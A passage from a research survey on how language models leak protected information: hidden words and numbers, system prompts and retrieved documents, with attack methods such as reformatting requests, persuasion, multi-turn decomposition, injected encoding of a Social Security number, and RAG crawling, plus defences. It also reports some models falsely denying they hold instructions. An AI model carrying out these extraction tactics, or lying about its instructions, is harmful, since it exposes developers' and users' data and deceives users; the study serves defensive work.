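Small models leaked little or nothing. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters stayed near chance, while one with 70 billion reached 84%, and the Gemma 3 family rose from 59% at 4 billion parameters to at least 83% at 12 billion. Larger models probably leak more because they use more of their context when choosing a setting or a character. Greater capability therefore doesn't eliminate this kind of leak, although it seems to have helped against direct requests.

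Short jokes did not leak the secret, with scores between 46% and 55%. Models tend to tell the same few jokes whatever the context holds. Opus told a joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets. Jokes with several paragraphs of setup did leak, at about 70% for Sonnet and DeepSeek, so short jokes were safer because they involved so few choices, not because they were humorous.

Even the short jokes may have revealed that there was a secret. Without a secret word, Opus told a joke about a library all 15 times, so the atoms joke would have shown an observer that the context was different. But the two conditions also used different system prompts, which alone could have changed the joke.

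### Why hiding harder reverses the signal

When models were instructed to "actively hide" the secret word by avoiding every association with it, most scores fell well below 50%, and GPT-5.4's fell to 9%. A guesser with no information would be right half the time, so one that is right only 9% of the time must be picking up something about the secret.

Sonnet's stories show how this happens. Under this instruction, it set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, whatever the secret, but it set the story whose secret was "lighthouse" in a hospital waiting room. A guesser who looks for the word "lighthouse" will naturally but wrongly choose a story about a lighthouse keeper over the hospital story. Someone who knows that the model is avoiding its secret can choose the hospital story instead.

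A reader without that knowledge learns much less. Guessers named the exact word in 45 of 210 attempts under "don't reveal" and in 2 of 210 under "actively hide". Telling guessers to look for topics that the writer seemed to avoid brought Opus's stories to 60% and Grok's to 70%, but left the others below 50%. The stronger "actively hide" instruction thus protects fairly well against a casual reader but poorly against one who can compare several outputs.

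Holtzman and West also tried a decoy, telling the model to focus on a second, unrelated word. With Llama 4, the guesser's success on the real secret fell from 79% to 51%, and it detected the decoy 71% of the time. Success on the real secret also fell by 16 to 19 points with DeepSeek and Opus, but the decoy didn't help with Sonnet. In 75 trials of free guessing, the guesser named the real word 12 times and the decoy 9 times but never both from the same story, which suggests that one idea tends to dominate each story. A decoy might therefore help hide a single word, but it's unclear whether it would help hide a whole file of personal details, or how much a second topic would harm a business report.

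### Numbers recovered from ordinary answers

A number such as 5831 has no obvious associations, unlike the word "violin", which is associated with wood, strings and concert halls. Fairoze and colleagues therefore looked for statistical leakage. They told the eight models to protect a random number of one, two, four or eight digits and then gave them harmless tasks, many of which involved making up numbers. For each model and length, they drew 1,000 secrets, collected ten answers to every prompt, and trained small language models to infer the secret from the answers. They kept a tenth of the secrets for testing these decoders.

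The decoders recovered single digits perfectly from six of the eight models. They recovered every two-digit secret from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 1% by guessing. With four digits, they got the whole number right in 82% of cases for Opus and 44% for Gemini. With eight digits, they did best on Gemini, recovering 41% of the individual digits, mostly from the start of the number, compared with 10% by chance. Only GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast stayed at chance from four digits upwards.

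The 82% success rate depended on adapting each request to what the attacker had already learned. The attacker asks for 100 random four-digit numbers, infers the first digit, then asks for 100 more that begin with that digit, and repeats this for the remaining digits. This nearly doubled the success rate against Opus, from 44%, but didn't help against Gemini. Arithmetic suggests why it can work. There are 10,000 four-digit strings, so any given one will almost certainly be missing from a list of 100, and the attacker learns nothing from its absence. Once the first three digits are known, only ten candidates remain. Each should appear about ten times in the next list, so the attacker would notice if one were missing.

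These are best-case results, because Fairoze and colleagues chose the most revealing prompt and decoder for each model and secret length. Every two-digit number in the test had also occurred in the training data. That is fair in one sense, because a real attacker could easily collect answers for all 100 possibilities. The researchers also tested decoders on two-digit secrets missing from the training data, with other numbers in the context. Averaged over five training runs, exact recovery was 38% for Opus and 54% for Gemini, with large variation between runs. In the corresponding four-digit test, it was about 1% and 2%, still more than a hundred times the chance rate.

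Answers can reveal a secret even after their digits are removed. In another test, the models answered 178 real requests from a public collection of chats while protecting a single digit, and the researchers deleted every digit from the answers before decoding them. A decoder that used only the general content of Opus's answers still identified the secret 61% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. For GPT-5.4, a decoder based on response length was right 41% of the time. The main experiment found no trace of the secret in open-ended answers, but its secrets there had two digits, so longer secrets may leave fainter traces in ordinary text.

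### Suppression as an explanation

Fairoze and colleagues attribute the leak to suppression, meaning that the model avoids the protected value. Their most convincing evidence comes from contexts with several numbers, only one of which the model had to protect. Decoders recovered the protected number from four models far more often than chance, but never did better than chance on the unprotected numbers. If models were merely echoing the context, the unprotected numbers should have leaked too.

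Across the eight models, those that suppressed more also tended to leak more. The rank correlation was 0.95, where 1 would mean that both measures put the models in the same order. Most of this correlation comes from the gap between models that suppress strongly and leak and models that hardly do either, so it doesn't show that suppression and leakage rise together within each group. Among the three models that the researchers class as leaky in this comparison, the correlation fell to 0.50, but three data points are too few to draw a conclusion from. Opus suppressed less than GPT-5.4 (0.63 against 0.69) and leaked more.

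The wording of the confidentiality instruction affected how much some models leaked. The researchers trained a decoder for each model on answers written under one standard instruction, then tested it on answers the model wrote under other instructions. For two-digit secrets in Opus, the decoder got 64% of the digits right when the instruction was a long formal policy, 43% under the standard wording, and 5% under a short request to keep the number private, compared with 10% expected by chance. GPT-5.4 followed a similar pattern, while Gemini leaked about equally under every wording.

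The low figure is hard to interpret, because a decoder trained on one instruction may fail on another, and a new decoder might have found something. But that can't explain why the formal policy leaked more than the wording the decoder was trained on, and the researchers also saw almost no suppression under casual wordings. The result fits Holtzman and West's finding that a stronger instruction can leave a strong signal of its own. This doesn't mean developers should write weak instructions, since a casual request for privacy might do less to keep the assistant from telling a colleague who simply asks.

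Suppression probably explains only part of the leak. Fairoze and colleagues also followed an open model, OLMo 3 32B Think, through its training. Before the model had learned to follow instructions, the decoder's remaining uncertainty about a two-digit secret was already down to 2.91 bits, from 6.64 bits with no leakage. Further training reduced it to 1.37 bits. So training to follow instructions made the leak worse, but most of the leak was there before the model had learned to obey an order to keep something private.

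### What the attacker has to know

The attacker in these experiments knows which model the assistant runs on and how many digits the secret has. The context explicitly marks the number as something to protect. The digits are random, whereas a real PIN is often a date, which could make it easier or harder to recover. A longer context full of other material weakened the attack for most models. When the secret was one line in a memory file among other numbers, recovery of two-digit secrets fell from 49% to 1% for GPT-5.4 and from 38% to 3% for Opus, but stayed at about 60% for Gemini.

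The attacker makes most of the queries during preparation, before approaching any victim. Preparing the two-digit attack took 4,000 to 10,000 queries, which cost $54 to $134 for Opus. The adaptive four-digit attack took 200,000 queries and about $5,000. After that, the attacker needs only a few answers from each victim and can reuse the decoder on everyone whose assistant runs on the same model. Limiting queries to the victim's assistant wouldn't affect this preparation.

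### From numbers to memories and a Social Security number

Facts about a person are closer to what assistants really hold, but the decoder for user memories raised many false alarms. Fairoze and colleagues compared it with a judge model that looked for the facts in the text. At the judge's false-alarm rate of 2.4%, the decoder detected 14% of the memories that were present, and the judge detected 8%.

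One of its successes was an email explaining changes in someone's productivity at work. The email mentioned four days of leave for a court case, which the judge noticed too. The decoder also correctly reported that the context contained a memory about two books on adoption, though the email never mentioned adoption. The experiment used a single user profile, and the attacker already had the list of candidate facts. It therefore shows that an attacker can use an email to tell which known facts were in the assistant's context, but not that a stranger could discover an unknown fact this way. Nobody has yet repeated the experiment across many users.

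In the last experiment, injected text made an assistant encode a Social Security number in its replies. Neither Opus nor Gemini 3.1 Pro disclosed any of the number in 350 direct requests per model. With the injection, the researchers recovered the complete number in 52 of 70 trials with Opus and 29 of 70 with Gemini. Opus also wrote the number in plain text in 69 of its 70 trials while working out how to encode it. A filter that searched the output for the number would have caught nearly all of the Opus trials but none of the Gemini trials, because Gemini never wrote the number in plain text.

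## Attempts to extract system prompts

Leaks of a company's system prompt are harder to verify than leaks of a six-character password planted by a researcher, which can be checked immediately. The prompt can be thousands of words long, a paraphrase of its rules may be as useful to a competitor as the exact text, and outsiders who extract it usually have no original to compare it with. Reported success rates therefore depend as much on how success is measured as on the models.

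### How the attacks developed

*Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) traces the idea to Perez and Ribeiro (2022). They distinguished goal hijacking, in which an attacker makes a model do a different task, from prompt leaking, in which the attacker makes it print its instructions.

Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito began the systematic measurement of prompt extraction in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023). They wrote five simple requests, had GPT-4 paraphrase them into a hundred more, and sent them to 11 models whose system prompts they knew. They recovered at least 90% of the tokens in 68% to 95% of prompts, depending on the model. Recovering one prompt from GPT-4 cost less than a dollar. Models that label the system prompt and the user's message separately leaked about as much as those that don't.

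*PLeak* (2024) replaced handwritten requests with an automated search. The attacker adjusts a query until a substitute model outputs as much as possible of a set of prompts the attacker already knows, then sends the query to the real target. *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Das, Amini and Wu, 2025) cites results for a Llama model in which PLeak recovered 73% of prompts exactly, compared with 15% for Perez and Ribeiro's method.

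### Why each class of attack can work

A direct request can succeed because training rewards a model for following instructions, and a request for hidden text is itself an instruction. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, disclosed its system prompt when the researchers said they wanted to compare it with its subagents' prompts. Even with a confidentiality instruction, the model still has to choose between that instruction and the request. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examined attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it produces the next one. In successful attacks, attention shifted early in the answer from the defensive instruction towards the attacker's message.

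Asking for a system prompt in another format makes disclosure look like a routine conversion task. In *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026) selected 46 system prompts that their models consistently protected against direct requests. When they asked for the same text in YAML, a format for configuration files, GPT-4.1-mini leaked some or all of it in 96% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 61%. With Base64, which encodes text as an unreadable string, the rates were 9% and 4%. Disguising the text was much less effective than making the request look like a different task. Asking for a translation can work similarly, and it also defeats filters that search the output for the original English text.

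Some attackers use persuasion to exploit the tension between helpfulness and secrecy. They claim to be auditors, invent deadlines, or tell the model that other assistants have already shared their instructions. A model that recognises one such attempt may still disclose information in response to another. Claude Opus 4.5 called one appeal to regulations manipulative, but gave a fuller account of its guidelines in a later conversation that built up from small questions.

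That later conversation used multi-turn decomposition, in which someone asks for only a little at a time. Each answer also becomes part of the context, and models tend to stay consistent with what they have already written. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an experiment in which several rounds of conversation raised the average success rate from 17.7% to 86.2%.

Automated optimisation can combine all of these. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called ExtraHerO, which uses one model to compare the target's answers with a template of a typical system prompt and identify what is missing. A second model writes the next question to fill the gap. The attack rebuilds the prompt section by section, which suits long prompts with tool descriptions and several layers of rules. ExtraHerO differs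 from the inversion methods described earlier, which can reconstruct a prompt from answers to ordinary questions.

### Measuring what came out

Zhang and colleagues count an exact match when every sentence of the true prompt p appears word for word in the attacker's guess g. Because a changed capital letter is enough to fail this test, they also measure overlap,

LCS(p, g) / |p|,

where LCS is the length of the longest sequence of tokens that occurs in both texts in the same order, and |p| is the number of tokens in the prompt. They count 0.9 or more as a success. For GPT-3.5, the success rate was 47% by exact match and 88% by overlap.

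Das and colleagues define "exact match" more strictly. The output has to equal the prompt with nothing added, so a complete leak counts as a failure if the model adds a polite opening line. In the comparison they cite, the attack by Zhang and colleagues scores 0.4% on a Llama model, while Zhang and colleagues report 45% for the smallest Llama 2 chat model. Much of the gap probably comes from the definition, though the prompts may differ too.

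Text can score high on overlap with a prompt even when it means the opposite. Li and colleagues give the example of a prompt that tells an agent to access a user's calendar and summarise coming events. A false version that tells the agent to refuse scores 84%, while a correct paraphrase scores 27%. Overlap can also miss leaks that are paraphrased. Jawad and Brunel (2025), in *PSM*, sent GPT-5-mini polite requests for its instructions. They found no leaks by overlap, but a judge model that looked for paraphrases found leaks in 54% of attempts.

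Semantic similarity is meant to solve this problem. A separate model turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the researcher computes the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

sim(A, B) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

Texts with the same meaning should have a similarity score close to 1, but texts that merely belong to the same genre can also score that high. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, the hidden prompt described a warehouse bot with three tools and a procedure for reordering stock. One attack got back only the bot's report form, filled in with "N/A" and a complaint that the user had given no product number, yet its similarity to the prompt was 0.83. Li and colleagues therefore also measure the share of a prompt's key terms, such as roles, tools and constraints, that an extraction recovers. The form scored 43%. This measure can mislead too,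 because a list of key terms doesn't show whether the prompt requires an action or forbids it.

Researchers can't use any of these measures when nobody outside the company knows the true prompt. They instead check whether repeated extractions agree, assuming that random inventions would differ. Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption on known prompts. They trained a small model on 16,000 extractions to estimate how much of the real prompt each one contained, based on its agreement with other attempts. When the small model was at least 90% confident, it was right more than 90% of the time on nearly all the models they examined. But researchers can't use agreement to detect an invention that a model repeats every time.

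### JustAsk and its 41 models

The attacker that Zheng and colleagues built, JustAsk, is itself a programming agent. It has 14 tactics for single messages and 14 patterns for longer conversations. The researchers wrote both lists in advance, so all that JustAsk learns is which tactic to try next on a given model. It picks the tactic s with the highest value of

r̄ₛ + √2 × √(ln N / nₛ),

where r̄ₛ is the tactic's success rate so far, nₛ is how often JustAsk has tried it, and N is the total number of attempts. The second term favours tactics that it has rarely tried. After ten attempts, a tactic with three successes in five tries has a value of 1.56, and one that failed on its only try has 2.15, so JustAsk gives the failed one another chance. It has 20 attempts per model.

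Zheng and colleagues ran JustAsk on 41 commercially available models in January 2026 and report success on all of them. They define success as a consistency score of at least 0.7. The score averages the similarity between extractions that used the same tactic and the similarity between extractions that used different tactics. The lowest score was 0.715, and the success rate falls to 73% with a threshold of 0.8 and to 46% with 0.85. For 33 models, a single message inviting the model to reflect on its guidelines was enough. The other eight, including GPT-5.2-codex, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, required longer conversations.

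Most of the extracted prompts (68%) contained little more than the model's identity and general commitments to being helpful, honest and harmless. The researchers classed 29% as detailed reconstructions with specific rules and 2% as verbatim.

The checks against known prompts are more impressive. JustAsk's version of the system prompt for xAI's Grok models had a similarity of 0.89 to the one xAI had published. For one of Claude Code's subagents, the similarity to text recovered from the installed program was 0.94. In March 2026 Claude Code's source leaked through a file in a public software registry, which allowed a fuller comparison. The project's web page, *Your system prompt was never a secret* (2026), puts the match between the source and the project's January extractions at 85% to 95%. One extraction missed only one forbidden command. Another lacked two sections and about 40% of the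 detailed rules on code style, and a third contained explanations that weren't in the source. Results also varied between two other programming agents whose prompts are public, with a similarity of 0.87 for Google's Gemini CLI but only 0.67 for OpenAI's Codex CLI.

These results show that JustAsk can recover real prompts, but not that it did so for all 41 models. Eleven of the models named the wrong company as their developer, and six of those never gave the right one in response to any of JustAsk's questions. A model can therefore consistently repeat a false statement about itself, probably because it learned the statement from other models' output during training.

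In many cases, there may also have been no hidden prompt to find. Zheng and colleagues reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many providers, and developers who use such an interface normally write the system prompt themselves. Claude Opus 4.5 described its principles but denied having a document it could quote, which may have been true. The paper gives two answers as an example of a successful extraction. In both, the assistant says it values being helpful and honest and declines illegal requests. Their similarity is 0.89, but almost any assistant would describe itself this way with or without a system prompt.

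Zheng and colleagues defend the score by reporting a correlation of 0.94 between consistency and similarity to the true prompt in tests where a true prompt existed. They acknowledge that the score otherwise measures agreement rather than accuracy. Running JustAsk on models with an empty system prompt would show how well they score when there is nothing to extract, but the paper reports no such control. The 100% figure is therefore best understood as the share of models that describe their guidelines consistently.

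### How much "do not reveal" helps

Zheng and colleagues also wrote their own system prompts for GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast. When they added a sentence asking the model not to share its configuration, the average similarity between the extracted and true prompts fell by only 6.0%, and for Claude it rose slightly. A much longer instruction, which listed the attack tactics and supplied a standard refusal, reduced similarity by 18.4%.

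Li and colleagues conclude that attacks largely degrade under such an instruction. They tested six attacks on GPT-4o. The share of key terms that ExtraHerO recovered fell from 50% to 15%, and the average share across the six attacks fell by more than half. Average similarity to the prompt fell by only 6.9%, almost the same drop as in the other study. The instruction apparently removed many of the specifics but left text that still sounded like the prompt.

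The prompts in the two studies also differed. Zheng and colleagues built theirs from the identities and general principles that JustAsk had extracted from the same models. A model can produce much of that material without using its prompt, so similarity stays high even when the instruction works. Li and colleagues used prompts for specific tasks, with tools and output formats that a model would be unlikely to guess. Their result may still overstate how well the defence works, because they didn't design any of the six attacks to overcome a defence.

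Two other studies show how much the outcome depends on the model and the definition of success.

| Study | Model | Measure | Without instruction | With instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Four models | Average similarity | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4o | Average similarity, six attacks | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4o | Key terms recovered, six attacks | 19% | 9% |
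| Das and colleagues | GPT-4 | Prompts recovered with similarity of at least 0.9 | 46–99% | 0% |
| Das and colleagues | Gemma 2 | Prompts recovered with similarity of at least 0.9 | 68–89% | 65–75% |
| Jawad and Brunel | GPT-4.1-mini | Attempts that a judge model called leaks | 59% | 51% |
| Jawad and Brunel | GPT-4o-mini | Attempts that a judge model called leaks | 27% | 11% |

The zero for GPT-4 means no extraction came very close to the original, so a fairly accurate summary could still have leaked. Das and colleagues also list identical results for all three attacks under the instruction, which suggests they may have measured only one attack. None of these studies includes the strongest models of late 2026, which resist direct attacks far better in their developers' own tests.

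Yang and colleagues tried to extract system prompts from 1,200 public applications on six platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store and ByteDance's Coze. They confirmed leaks with the developer where possible. Otherwise, they counted a leak only if at least seven of ten repetitions produced consistent text and two reviewers agreed. By these criteria, 1,064 applications (89%) leaked their prompts. About 52% of the leaked prompts contained an instruction against disclosure.

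That 52% doesn't by itself show that the instructions failed, since nobody knows how many of the 136 applications that didn't leak also had one. But about 553 applications leaked despite an instruction. Even if an instruction protected all 136 others, the leak rate among applications with one would be 553 / (553 + 136), or 80%, so on these platforms an instruction prevented at most one leak in five.

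### Defences built for system prompts

An instruction might work better if its wording were the result of a systematic search. Jawad and Brunel's method, PSM, looks for a suffix S to add to the system prompt P. It tries to minimise leakage L while keeping usefulness U above a set level, by giving each candidate the penalty score

L(P + S) + 100 × max(0, 0.9 − U(P + S)).

L is a smoothed version of the highest overlap that any of 50 attacks achieves. U measures how closely the model's answers to ordinary questions match reference answers, relative to its performance before the change. GPT-4o-mini writes five suffixes per round for up to ten rounds, and after the first round it is given the scores of the best suffixes so far. The developer doesn't need access to the model's weights, and the finished suffix adds almost nothing to the cost of an answer.

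On one set of attacks that the search hadn't used, the leak rate fell from 59% to 5% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 42% to 8% for GPT-5-mini, while usefulness stayed at about 100% or slightly above. A plain "do not reveal" instruction reduced leaks much less in the same tests. However, the experiments covered only three small models and single-message attacks, and no attacker tried to adapt to the finished suffix.

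Prompt rewriting has a similar aim but changes the confidentiality rule itself. Sahu and colleagues had a reasoning model rewrite vague secrecy instructions as explicit rules that also covered partial disclosure and took priority over users' requests. Leaks in YAML format fell from 61% to 4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only from 96% to 63% for GPT-4.1-mini.

Output filters can block leaks even when the model doesn't refuse to reveal its prompt. A common version blocks any answer that contains five consecutive words from the system prompt. In Jawad and Brunel's tests, it reduced GPT-4.1-mini's leak rate from 59% to 3%. When the attacker asked for the answer in another language, 48% of attempts succeeded despite the filter.

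Some attacks are easier to recognise from a series of messages than from any single one. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGuard, which first scores each message separately and blocks obvious attempts. It then links each new message to the most similar earlier one if the two are similar enough. A person who keeps rephrasing the same request produces a growing cluster of linked messages. A statistical test picks out unusually large clusters, and a small neural network classifies them by whether their shape resembles an attack or ordinary work, such as repeated edits to a letter.

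AdvGuard detected 91% to 100% of attack messages in mixed traffic and flagged at most 3.4% of harmless ones. In these tests, one message in ten was an attack, which is probably far more than a real service sees. If only one in a thousand were an attack, a false-alarm rate of 3.4% would flag about 34 harmless messages for every attack. Against two adaptive attacks on small open models, AdvGuard reduced the rate of exact recovery from 73–95% to at most 1%.

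Its main weakness is the amount of history it needs. The cluster analysis begins only when a cluster contains 30 messages, while JustAsk succeeded on its first attempt with 85% of models. Short attacks therefore face only the first stage, which caught 69% of attack messages when Nayan and colleagues tested it alone in conversational traffic. Attackers can also spread their questions over several accounts, a case the researchers exclude.

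Yang and colleagues compared seven existing defences and found that adding defensive instructions kept applications useful but gave weak protection. Output detection and trained replacements for the prompt protected better but made applications less useful. Their own method, AREA, adds a short sequence of trained numbers after the defensive instruction to keep the model's attention on that instruction. It matched the protection of the strongest methods with over 33% better usefulness. AREA requires access to the model's weights, so platform operators can use it but most developers can't.

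### Should system prompts be secret?

Companies that build on someone else's model often have little to protect besides their system prompts, because competitors can rent the same model. A prompt that took months to refine may be most of what distinguishes a product. Zhang and colleagues note that people buy and sell prompts on marketplaces. Alibaba and Baidu classed the leaks that Yang and colleagues reported to them as medium-severity vulnerabilities.

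The security argument for keeping a system prompt secret is that attackers can use a leaked one to learn which tools an assistant has and when it refuses. Li and colleagues tried to measure this advantage. Prompt injection succeeded against their chatbot 13% of the time without an extracted prompt and 77% of the time with one extracted by ExtraHerO. But they also changed the wording of the injection between the two conditions. Another extraction method, which had recovered less than 1% of the key terms, still raised the success rate to 41%, so the new wording may account for a good part of the gain.

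OWASP, a foundation that publishes widely used lists of software risks, includes system prompt leakage in its 2025 top ten for applications built on language models, but it advises developers not to treat the prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. Passwords and access keys belong outside the prompt, and ordinary software should enforce permissions. Yang and colleagues describe a popular travel planner whose developer had put the access key for a map service into the system prompt, so anyone who extracted the prompt could use the service at the developer's expense. If the program had held the key and made the map requests itself, the same leak would have revealed only instructions. About 1.6% of the leaked prompts contained keys or other access details, and 2.9% contained personal information about the developer.

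Following this advice removes much of the security reason for keeping prompts secret, but not the commercial reason. Both reasons conflict with the interests of users, who can't tell from an answer whether an assistant has been instructed to recommend certain products or avoid certain subjects. Zheng and colleagues argue that developers should treat their prompts as effectively public anyway. Their evidence from the 41 models doesn't fully support this claim, but the results for Claude Code and the 1,200 applications support it as a cautious working assumption.

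Two large developers publish prompts voluntarily. Anthropic has included dated copies of the main system prompts for its Claude apps in its release notes since August 2024, but these leave out tool descriptions and don't cover products that other companies build on Claude. xAI put Grok's prompts in a public GitHub repository in May 2025, after an unauthorised change had made Grok bring up South African racial politics in unrelated conversations. Readers can see what changed between versions there, which is useful after such an incident. In both cases, users must trust that the published text is the one in use. Extraction can serve as an independent check, as with the similarity of 0.89 for Grok.

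### Declining and denying

An assistant can keep a system prompt confidential without lying about it, for example by saying "I can't share my instructions." If it has a system prompt but says it has no instructions, that statement is false and leaves the user with no reason to ask whose interests the assistant has been told to serve.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, generally treats the contents of system prompts as privileged. It tells models to refuse people who probe for them, without confirming or denying particular contents, and to be honest with users. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lets Claude decline to share a system prompt but says Claude should basically never lie or actively deceive anyone. Both documents allow a refusal, but a false claim to have no prompt conflicts with their rules on honesty. Actual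 behaviour varies, and some models in the experiments with secret numbers falsely denied having one.

Some defences encourage models to deny that they hold confidential information. Sahu and colleagues' rewritten prompt forbids the model to acknowledge that a secret key exists. A model can obey by refusing to discuss the subject, but it may also answer "no" to a user who asks whether it holds a key. Decoys go further because they work only if the attacker believes a fake prompt is real, and they deceive honest users who ask the same question too. They were also unreliable in Jawad and Brunel's tests, where a fake prompt lowered the leak rate from 59% to 41% for GPT-4.1-mini but raised it from 27% to 32% for GPT-4o-mini.

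If a model refuses only when it has a system prompt to hide, the refusal reveals that the prompt exists. A developer who wants to conceal this can have the assistant give every user the same reply, for example that it doesn't discuss any instructions it may have. That reply is true whether or not a system prompt exists, so it doesn't reveal whether there is one.

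## Experiments on extracting retrieved documents and stored records

A system prompt is in the context of every conversation, so an attacker only has to make the model repeat it. Documents in a retrieval store are harder to extract because the context holds only a few passages at a time, out of thousands or millions. The attacker first has to make the system retrieve the right passages, and then make the model repeat them.

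### How retrieval works

Developers call the technique retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It has four steps.

1. The program splits each document into passages, typically of a few hundred words.
2. An embedding model converts each passage into numbers, and the program stores them in an index.
3. When a query arrives, the program embeds it in the same way and selects the k passages whose numbers are closest to it. In most of the experiments below, k is between 2 and 10.
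4. The program joins these passages to the query, and the model reads both.

In the notation of Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good and The Bad*, the answer is

a = M(R(q, D) ‖ q),

where D is the store, q the query, R(q, D) the selected passages and M the model. The third step ranks passages by similarity alone. If the store contains an email about Hanna's hospital appointment, a question about Thursday's absences will probably fetch it for anyone who asks, unless the program also checks permissions.

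### Two different failures

The program can fail by fetching a passage the asker has no right to see. For example, Hanna's email shouldn't enter the context when her colleague is asking. The remedy is to check permissions before retrieval.

The other is that the assistant is allowed to use a passage but repeats more of it than the owner intended. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) gives the example of a medical assistant that answers a general question about the side effects of radiation therapy and includes identifiable details from a patient's file. A company may also let customers ask about anything in its repair manuals without wanting them to copy the manuals. A permission check doesn't prevent the copying, because every customer passes it.

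*Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 118 papers on protecting retrieval systems and found that only 21 (17.8%) mainly measured whether protected content reached a user or whether an attacker could reconstruct it. Others measured, for example, whether a document's owner could later prove that a system had used it.

### The first extraction studies

Zeng and colleagues built each attack query from two parts, one to steer the retrieval and one to make the model repeat the retrieved text. They used collections of about 500,000 emails from the energy company Enron and 200,000 doctor-patient conversations. When the first part was random web text, 250 queries retrieved 452 different emails, and GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 208 texts that closely resembled stored ones. Those texts amount to a large share of what the queries retrieved but less than 0.1% of the email collection.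 An attacker who wants specific information needs only a small part of the collection. When the first part was a phrase that often precedes contact details, another 250 queries extracted 205 pieces of personal information.

In *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attacked 25 custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that people set up with their own instructions and files. All 25 disclosed text from their files, 17 after one query and the rest after two.

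The researchers then tried to copy long texts with 100 queries each. They recovered about 42% of the first Harry Potter novel, which has 77,000 words, from a custom GPT that held all seven. They recovered 3% of the 1,569,000 words of Wikipedia articles held by another. The second attack extracted more text, roughly 50,000 words compared with 32,000, but a smaller percentage because the source was 20 times as long. Some of the novel's text may also have come from the model's training data.

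### Newer attacks that demand the text

*LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared six published attacks on newer models, allowing each 200 queries. The results depended heavily on the model. Against a store of company emails, one attack scored 88% with Gemini 3 Flash and 83% with GPT-5.1, but 7% with DeepSeek-V3. Another scored 3% with GPT-5.1 and 64% with DeepSeek-V3. Each score is a percentage of the maximum that 200 queries could have retrieved, so it doesn't show how much of the store leaked.

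The *LeakDojo* experiments also explain the swings. Leakage is roughly the product of two rates:

leakage ≈ coverage × compliance.

Coverage is the number of distinct passages the queries fetch, as a share of the possible maximum, and compliance is the share of queries for which the model reproduces a passage. For the attack that scored 83% with GPT-5.1, coverage times compliance is 0.857 × 0.990 ≈ 0.85. For the one that scored 3%, it is 0.576 × 0.040 ≈ 0.02. The second attack fetched many passages, but GPT-5.1 rarely followed the command to repeat them.

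To extract more of the stored passages, Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues (*SNAPRAG*, 2026) take a passage they have already extracted and replace its tokens until its embedding is far from everything seen so far. They add a command to repeat the retrieved text and send the result as the next query. The attacker needs an embedding model but no knowledge of the target's embedding model. On five test systems with 1,000 passages each, the attack recovered 68.5% to 96.9% of the stored passages.

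A passage counted as recovered if its overlap with the original exceeded 0.5 on a scale where 1 means identical wording, so some recovered passages may have had large gaps. The systems ran on small open models with at most 8 billion parameters. The attack still recovered 50.7% to 96.3% when the researchers added Llama Guard 3, a moderation filter that checks for hazards such as violent crime and isn't designed to detect copying.

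### Attacks made of ordinary questions

A model that refuses to repeat its context will still answer questions about it. *Connect the Dots* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RAGCrawler, an attack that exploits this without ever asking for the original text. It collects the facts from each answer in a graph of things and their relations, then looks for gaps. If the graph contains fixes for two software faults but none for a third, its next question is how to fix the third.

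With 1,000 questions per 1,000-document store, RAGCrawler reached 66.8% of the documents on average. IKEA, an earlier attack that uses ordinary questions, reached 46.1%, and RAGThief, which instructs the system to output the text, reached 9.6%. When the target ran on GPT-4o mini, RAGThief reached no documents, while RAGCrawler still reached between 46.5% and 79.9%.

These figures count every document the program fetched while answering, even if the answer used only one sentence of it. Coşğun and colleagues ran RAGCrawler on their own test systems and found that it got them to fetch 38.4% to 84.1% of the passages, but they reproduced at most 1.0% closely enough to count as recovered. Whether that is a serious leak depends on what the owner wants to protect. A publisher may care mostly about the wording, but a paraphrase of Hanna's email would still reveal what she wrote.

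To test how useful the stolen facts were, Yao and colleagues built a substitute assistant from them. It answered between 38% and 53% of test questions and refused the rest, so the share of the service that was copied was smaller than the two thirds of documents that were reached.

| Study | Store | What the attacker sends | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | About 500,000 emails | Random web text with a command to repeat | 250 | Close copies of less than 0.1% |
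| Qi and colleagues | Seven novels, of which the attack targeted the first (77,000 words) | Questions on each chapter with a command | 100 | 42% of the first novel |
| Qi and colleagues | Wikipedia articles, 1,569,000 words | General questions with a command | 100 | 3% of the text |
| Coşğun and colleagues | 1,000 passages | Altered passages with a command | 1,000–2,000 | 68.5–96.9% of passages |
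| Yao and colleagues | 1,000 documents | Ordinary questions | 1,000 | 66.8% of documents fetched, on average |

In every row, the attacker saw only the text of the answers. The high percentages come from small stores. A query fetches at most k passages, so reaching a share c of a store with N passages takes at least

c × N / k

queries. Reaching half of a million passages with k = 10 would take at least 50,000 queries, and in practice more, because queries often fetch the same passages again. Copying a large company's whole archive this way would be slow, but finding what it contains about Hanna might take only a few questions.

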